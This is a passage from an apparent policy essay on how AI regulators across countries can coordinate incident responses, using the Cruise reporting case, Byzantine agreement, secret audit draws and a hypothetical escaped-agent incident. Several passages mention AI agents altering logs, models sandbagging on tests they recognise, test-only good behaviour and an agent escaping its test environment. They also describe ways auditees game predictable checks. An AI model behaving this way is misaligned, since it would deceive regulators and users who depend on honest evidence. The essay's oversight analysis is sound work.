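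Regulators could promise to tell each other within a day if a developer threatens to leave a market, and to announce joint restrictions at the same hour. The developer would then have to leave all the markets or none.

Companies don't always carry out these threats. In January 2021, Google said it would withdraw its search engine from Australia if a proposed law made it pay news publishers. Parliament passed an amended law the next month, and Google stayed. But Meta did block news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 over a similar law. Regulators should take a threat to remove one feature more seriously than a threat to leave.

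### Delaying through litigation

A restriction lapses after 14 days unless regulators renew it. A developer could contest every request for documents and hope that the restriction expires before inspectors find the cause of the incident. Regulators would see the developer file procedural objections on the last permitted day, often the same ones in several courts. They could respond by not counting toward the 14 days any day on which the developer owes them documents.

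The Cruise case shows how the law can make delay expensive for a company. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) took effect immediately. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, and the DMV then had up to 21 days to hold it, but the request did not postpone the suspension. Cruise could not resume commercial service until it showed that it had corrected the faults, so each week it spent arguing was another week without that service.

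Under California's AI law, by contrast, a model stays available while the attorney general's case continues. Because regulators can be wrong, a measure that takes effect at once also needs a quick appeal, such as one within the seven-day limit in the response table.

### Telling regulators different things

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what the company told officials, and Cruise (2024) filed the findings with a state regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed the authorities the next day.

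The table combines those findings with the DMV's order and federal prosecutors' account in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

| Audience | What it received on 2 and 3 October | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Federal road safety regulator (NHTSA) | A spoken summary and a written report that both omitted the dragging; a video call in which that part didn't play; later the same day, a copy of the full video | U.S. Attorney's Office |
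| California DMV | A video that ended when the car first stopped | California DMV |
| City police, fire and transport departments | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging | Cruise |
| State utilities commission | An offer to see the full video, which it declined, according to Cruise employees | Cruise |
| Journalists | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | Cruise |

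The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency, which CalMatters (2023) identified as NHTSA. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid a criminal fine of $500,000 over the false report, and NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty, as Chapman (2024) reports in *NHTSA*.

Cruise may not have planned any of this. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to let the full video "speak for itself", and that poor internet connections had probably disrupted it in three meetings. But the firm interviewed no regulators, and after 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents it couldn't establish which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, adds that the report omits General Motors' internal discussions, although General Motors was also the firm's client. Regulators should therefore respond when accounts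 differ, without waiting to learn whether the difference was deliberate.

The worst case for the agreement is a developer giving regulators different accounts of the same incident, because each regulator can follow the response table correctly and still respond differently from the others. A regulator that received a milder account then looks to its counterparts as if it is breaking its promise. A few incidents like this could end the regulators' cooperation even though they all followed the rules.

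### Why signed reports expose a contradiction

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in machines. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how computers can agree when a faulty component may send them conflicting information. They imagined a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All the loyal lieutenants must take the same action, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

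Here the developer is the commander, and regulators B and C are the lieutenants. The developer tells B that an incident is class 3 and tells C that it is class 2. When B phones C to compare, C can't tell whether the developer gave two accounts or B is exaggerating, perhaps to hurt a foreign company.

Lamport and colleagues report that no procedure can solve this for three participants if one is a traitor and the messages are oral, meaning that the sender controls everything in them. More than two-thirds of the participants must be honest, so tolerating one traitor requires at least four participants, and tolerating two requires at least seven.

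Adding a third regulator makes four parties, counting the developer. Regulators A, B and C each tell the others what the developer told them, then adopt the majority version, or an agreed default if all three differ. They reach the same answer even if the developer told each of them something different.

Signatures make the method work with any number of participants. The developer signs its report digitally, and each regulator forwards a copy of what it received to the others. If B and C find the developer's signature on two different reports, they know that only the developer could have produced both. They then need a shared rule for responding, such as adopting the higher class. One exchange of copies is enough if only the developer is dishonest. If a regulator might be helping it, the others need a second exchange, in which everyone passes on what they received in the first.

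Honest reports can also differ. Lamport and colleagues describe two processors that read a working clock while it is changing and get different times. Similarly, if a developer sends regulator B a report at eleven and regulator A an updated version at noon, the two regulators will have different reports. Each report should therefore have a version number and a time, and every version should go to every regulator.

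Regulators that can't legally exchange reports could check whether a developer sent them all the same one by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that a computer calculates from a file and that change if anyone alters a single character. A mismatch wouldn't show what the difference was, but each regulator could then require the developer to hand over every version it had sent. This works only if all recipients accept the same form in the same language, with any national questions in a separate annex.

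Comparing reports can't expose a developer that tells every regulator the same lie, because the procedure guarantees only that all participants use the same information. For important measurements, Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate sources, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. Regulators can use the victim's records as a second source. Even an honest developer can sign an incorrect report, because AI agents can alter logs. According to VOA, OpenAI's agents tried to do this during the Hugging Face intrusion. Regulators therefore need evidence held outside the developer's control.

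### Audits that a developer can't predict

Regulators also need to inspect developers that have reported nothing. Suppose there are twelve developers, and three regulators can each carry out three audits a year. If each regulator picks its three at random without consulting the others, it has a 3/4 chance of missing a given developer. The chance that all three miss that developer is (3/4)³, or 42.2%, so the developer has a 57.8% chance of being audited. If the regulators make one shared random draw of nine different developers, the chance is 75%.

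| | Independent random choice | Shared secret draw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given developer gets an audit | 57.8% | 75% |
| Developers audited, on average | 6.9 | 9 |
| Chance of finding a hidden incident if each audit has a 50% chance | 33% | 37.5% |

Without coordination, even four audits by each regulator would reach a given developer only 70% of the time. But the gain in the last row is smaller, because a second audit of the same company sometimes finds what the first one missed.

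The draw that decides which reports get checked must stay secret. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports a figure twelve times to an auditor who checks four of the reports. When the company knew which four, it reported those honestly, inflated the rest by five percentage points and never got caught. When it didn't know which four, the auditor caught it in all 30 runs, whether it inflated every report or only those it guessed would go unchecked. The simulated auditor always knew the true figure, which real auditors don't, so the detection rate is optimistic.

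Another of their simulated companies got a false report past an auditor's check by cutting its sample from 1,000 cases to 100, which widened the auditor's margin of error from about 3 points to almost 10. A minimum sample size stopped this. AI regulators should likewise specify how many logs a developer must provide, instead of accepting the developer's own selection.

One office could make the draw and tell each regulator only its own three developers, so that a leak from one regulator exposes three names instead of nine. The office would have to assign developers that each regulator can legally inspect. It should also draw again from all twelve every year, because otherwise a developer that had just been audited would know it was safe from another audit the next year.

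### Published limits or discretion

A developer that knows the exact limits can stay just below them, which is an argument for vaguer ones. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, much of whose content a court or official settles afterwards. Rules take more work to write but are easier for people to predict and for officials to apply, so rules are usually better for situations that recur often, and standards for rare and varied ones.

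By this reasoning, fixed limits suit unauthorised access by agents, which happened repeatedly in 2026. Catastrophes are rare and varied, so responding to them takes some judgement. Regulators also have reason to prefer rules because each must predict what the others will do.

Vague rules may also protect less than they seem to. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 companies that learn by trial and error how closely to obey. Under a vague rule, 36.7% of them settled just inside the legal limit. Under a precise, machine-readable rule, 41.1% did, and a measure of harm to consumers was about 15% higher. Using random audits and checks on actual harm, without increasing the total number of audits, lowered the share to 38% and almost eliminated the extra harm. Most of the improvement came from the checks on harm. The simulation relies on assumed costs and options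 for the companies, so it shows only that clear limits can attract companies, not how strongly they do in practice.

Regulators could therefore publish the classes and limits but keep secret whom they will inspect. They could also keep one discretionary power, to raise an incident by one class when a developer seems to have arranged its conduct to stay below a limit, provided two regulators agree and give written reasons. Mehta prefers limits that move with the technology, because developers find it harder to time releases around them. But frequent changes would also make it harder for regulators to predict each other, so a yearly review seems a reasonable compromise.

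Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars to cheat American emissions tests. Regulators ran the tests in a laboratory, using a published sequence of speeds. The software recognised a test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn, and switched on the full emissions controls only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference by driving cars with portable instruments, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its next models, and said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

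An AI developer could train a model to behave well on the tests that regulators use to decide whether to lift a restriction. A model might also do this without anyone intending it, since Mehta cites evidence that some frontier models deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. Regulators therefore need to check how the model behaves outside those tests, for example by searching records of ordinary use for the behaviour that the developer says it has fixed.

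### A minimum that lowers safety

A safety requirement can do harm even when everybody obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist company that adapts it for one use. The developer sets the system's initial safety level, and the specialist can then raise it. They share the revenue, which grows with the final safety level, and each company's cost grows with the square of its own improvement.

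In their example, a system with safety level s earns revenue s, and improving it by x costs x². If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, then without regulation each improves safety by 0.25, so the system reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires only the specialist to reach at least 0.49, the developer does nothing, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway or leave the market. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005.

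The loss of safety can be larger. With these figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum will reduce safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share.

Requirements for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. They wouldn't reach these levels without the requirements, because the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 once the developer had reached 0.5.

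The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that regulators can measure it exactly and that every violation is punished. It also concerns safety standards before release, so it applies only loosely to incident responses. Still, if regulators restrict only the companies that use a faulty AI model, they give its developer a reason to leave the repairs to its customers.

### When regulators misuse the agreement

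Regulators can exploit the rules too. A home regulator may protect its own developers because officials hope to work for them later or ministers want the investment. Mehta recommends a waiting period before officials may join AI companies, disclosure of private meetings, and enough technical staff to check companies' claims.

The voting record would also help reveal favouritism. Suppose a regulator disagrees with its counterparts about its own developers in ten cases, and votes for a lower class than they do in nine of them. If it were equally likely to vote higher or lower, it would vote lower at least nine times only about 1% of the time. The regulator might know its developers better than its counterparts do, but it should then be able to explain what the others missed.

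A government could also use the agreement against foreign companies or its own critics. Mehta warns that officials could use incident reports to monitor companies' capabilities, demand help for intelligence services or punish companies that have fallen out of favour. The proposed safeguards include a legal ban on using reports for other purposes, forms that exclude model weights and user data, court review, and an expiry date after which the system ends unless legislators renew it. Mehta takes the abrupt changes in American AI policy since 2025 as evidence that governments' aims can diverge from safety.

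Under the voting rule, two allied regulators could put a rival country's developer in class 3. Participants could let that classification lapse after 14 days unless a third regulator confirmed it from the evidence. Signed reports would also protect the developer, because a regulator that altered a report before forwarding it would invalidate the signature.

### The port incident with three accounts

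Suppose that the developer in the port incident sends A, B and C separate reports at hour 3. Every sentence in them is true.

| Regulator | What the report states | What it omits | Class on that report alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A new version of the agent left its test environment, and staff stopped the test | The port | 1 |
| B | An agent changed 2,400 bookings at the port | The link to the version on sale | 2 |
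| C | An internal test ended early, and the product on sale is working normally | The escape and the port | None |

If the regulators don't compare reports, A files its copy and C does nothing. B finds in the port's records that the agent first logged in 31 hours before the alarm, and votes for class 3. A and C vote against it because their reports mention no port and they assume B is describing a different incident. Only B restricts the agent, and it suspects A of shielding its own developer. Thousands of companies in C keep using the function that let the agent in.

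If the regulators compare fingerprints, C's duty officer finds at hour 5 that the three differ. By hour 8 the regulators have exchanged the texts, which together describe an escape, a break-in and a related product on sale. B adds the login record, and the incident reaches class 3 at hour 14, the same hour as when the developer reported honestly. The developer gains no time and loses its claim to a reduced fine, because the form asked for known victims and leaving out the port was misreporting.

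The developer can still delay a restriction in C, where the law requires a ten-day hearing first. Unlike the honest developer, this one refuses to switch the function off voluntarily. C gave notice at hour 30, so it can't restrict the function before hour 270, on the twelfth day. Until then, its regulator can publish a warning so that companies can disable the function themselves. A could protect them sooner by ordering the developer to switch it off for every customer, if A's law allows that.
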